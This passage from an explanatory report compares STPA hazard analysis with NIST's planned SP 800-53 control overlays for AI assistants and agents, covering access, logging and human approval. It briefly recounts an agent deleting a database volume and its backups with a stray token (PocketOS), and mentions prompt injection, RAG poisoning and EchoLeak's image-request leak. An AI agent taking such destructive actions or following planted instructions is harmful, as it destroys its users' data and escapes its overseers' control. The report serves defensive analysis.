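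These failures are imagined, so they show what an analyst might look for, not how often such failures happen. Barrett and colleagues limited the analysis to people supervising a process that contains AI, leaving out malicious people and interactions between several agents. Anyone applying their list to the office agent would still have to add the person who altered the printing firm's price list.

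### More than a thousand hazards for a hiking assistant

A hazard analysis of even a simple product can become very large. Hong and colleagues analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, and used GPT-4o to suggest entries at each step of the analysis. They identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. After merging similar entries, they still had 50 hazards, with 10 to 15 possible controls for each.

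Hong and colleagues would not otherwise have expected some of the hazards, such as recommending a trail in an ecologically sensitive area. Finding the hazards for all 145 losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than $2. Reviewing the results takes longer, because people still have to decide which hazards matter. Hong and colleagues developed controls for three: poor personalisation, the lack of a central way to monitor the system, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They did not develop any for recommending trails during dangerous conditions, although this seems more likely to get someone hurt. Their paper only illustrates the method, but a product team with limited time would also have to choose which hazards to address.

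The later steps did improve one of their controls, a proposed dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. When they asked how the people using it might fail, they found that nothing in the plan ensured that anyone would check the dashboard regularly, notice a problem or keep paying attention after many alerts. The original plan would have passed a checklist that required only that a dashboard exist.

Traditional STPA needs experienced analysts and a lot of work, so Hong and colleagues want language models to help. Models make long lists of hazards easy to produce, but a long list may look complete when it isn't. If the model and the analysts overlook the same tool, more prompts about the other tools won't reveal its hazards.

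### What NIST has published

NIST's *SP 800-53* is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems of all kinds. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege, the principle that people and programs should have only the access they need. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use. It can add or remove controls, set values such as how often to run a check, and explain how a control applies.

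The overlays would be voluntary. NIST describes them as a starting point from which organisations can take as many or as few suggestions as they need.

The project began in August 2025 with a concept paper that proposed five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) instead issued an annotated outline for predictive AI, which includes systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. In the outline, NIST planned an overview and four other volumes, one of which would cover both single-agent and multi-agent systems.

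| Planned volume | Control text published |
|---|---|
| Overview and method | Outline only |
| A: Predictive AI | Outline with 11 worked examples |
| B: Generative AI | None |
| C: AI developers | None |
| D: Single agents and multi-agent systems | None |

NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and volume A by the end of June 2026 and to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 2 December 2026, the project's main page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and the January outline. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October, when NIST renamed it after an executive order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

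RAG belongs to the use case for generative AI assistants. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides from September 2025, describes employees using a language model for tasks such as writing summaries. The model may run on the organisation's own computers or a supplier's, and the retrieved passages may come from private local sources, the web or both. The slides list data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and the compromise of connected resources among the risks, so the planned volume could cover attacks like PoisonedRAG and EchoLeak.

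An agent that also answers from a document collection would fit more than one volume. NIST says organisations can combine overlays, but the outline does not explain how to handle a risk that arises only from the combination.

### Access, logging and human approval

A comparison of three basic controls shows how little of the project is available so far.

| Control | Predictive AI | Assistants, including RAG | Single agents | Multi-agent systems | AI developers |
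|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Detailed guidance on least privilege | Named in an illustrative slide | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Logging | Named, without guidance | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Human approval | Not listed | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Under the access guidance for predictive AI, an organisation should identify the minimum rights that each user, service, model and data pipeline needs. The guidance suggests separate identities for programs that do different jobs, and applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people. For assistants, the slides list least privilege among possible controls against model poisoning, but label the list notional.

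The outline lists event logging and log review as likely additions but does not specify what a log should contain. It gives more detail on automated monitoring, which should track activity around the model and alert staff to possible attacks. None of the listed controls requires a person to approve an action. NIST says the list is incomplete and assumes organisations already use a standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. The omission is therefore not evidence that NIST considers approval unnecessary.

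NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* at least suggests why the requirements should differ. It describes agents as acting with limited human supervision, and multi-agent systems as coordinating their actions. The earlier cases indicate what this could mean for each control.

Access control in a RAG system has to cover which documents a search may return to each user, and in an agent it also has to cover individual operations. In a multi-agent system, the designer must also prevent an agent with few rights from getting a more privileged agent to act for it, which would be another case of the confused deputy problem.

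A RAG system's log should record the passages used for each answer. An agent's log also needs to record every tool call, its arguments and where those arguments came from. When several agents work together, the log has to show how each instruction passed from one agent to the next.

Human approval is least important for an assistant that cannot take actions. An agent needs approval before it takes an irreversible step, and in a multi-agent system that approval must come through a channel that none of the agents can use.

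These are inferences from the cases, not NIST requirements. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a separate concept paper, was still asking organisations how they might identify an agent and what information its identity should include. Detailed access rules for agents depend on the answers.

### A diagram or a catalogue

The catalogue's main advantage is that auditors can use it consistently. NIST already publishes methods for assessing *SP 800-53* controls, and many organisations have staff who know them. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect most controls for AI systems to resemble those for other software. The incidents support this view to some extent, since a token with narrower permissions or an independent backup would protect a database whether an agent or a person made the mistake.

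An organisation can have every control on a list and still miss how they interact. PocketOS had a separate staging system, backups and a hosting service that required a valid token. An auditor might have marked all three as present, yet one command with a stray token cut off both the data and the customer's backups.

An STPA team would have asked what happens if someone deletes a volume by mistake. Tracing the effects to the backups could have exposed the danger, but only if the diagram showed that the agent could reach the deletion command. A diagram based on Crane's understanding of his token would have left out that access. Similarly, in EchoLeak, an analyst who drew the reply as text on a screen would have missed the browser's request for an image. STPA prompts people to examine each connection in their diagram, but they need other evidence, such as a test of what each credential can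 do, to find missing connections.

A catalogue can also carry over an assumption from older software that no longer holds. The NIST outline recommends checking incoming data for system-level commands, much as existing tools identify SQL injection. That may work for machine sensor readings, but one of the outline's own examples is a system that screens résumés. If a language model does the screening, the system could have the recommended check and still be open to prompt injection, because a planted instruction can be an ordinary sentence.

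The evidence for STPA is modest. Barrett and colleagues cite earlier work on non-AI systems, in which it found hazards that other methods had missed. They also cite a 2025 study by Mylius, who applied it to an AI system and found that it can identify causes of failure that unstructured analysis may overlook. Barrett and colleagues did not compare it with other methods, and they warn that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Barrett, Hong, Doshi and their colleagues did not measure whether systems designed using STPA have fewer accidents. The NIST overlays for assistants and agents cannot be tested because they have no control text.

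An organisation can combine the two by using STPA to assess risks and the catalogue to select controls. The method that Pillitteri and Vassilev propose already includes a risk assessment, which comes before selecting controls and looking for gaps in existing ones. With this combination, the auditor could check each control against a hazard as well as checking that it exists.

The assessment also has to be updated when the system changes. One of the outline's worked examples is a control that requires an impact analysis of changes, because even a minor configuration change can alter a model's behaviour. For an agent, connecting a new tool should count as such a change. If someone gives the calendar agent a tool for posting to a team's chat channel, the privacy rule about email will not cover those posts until someone redraws the diagram and extends the rule.
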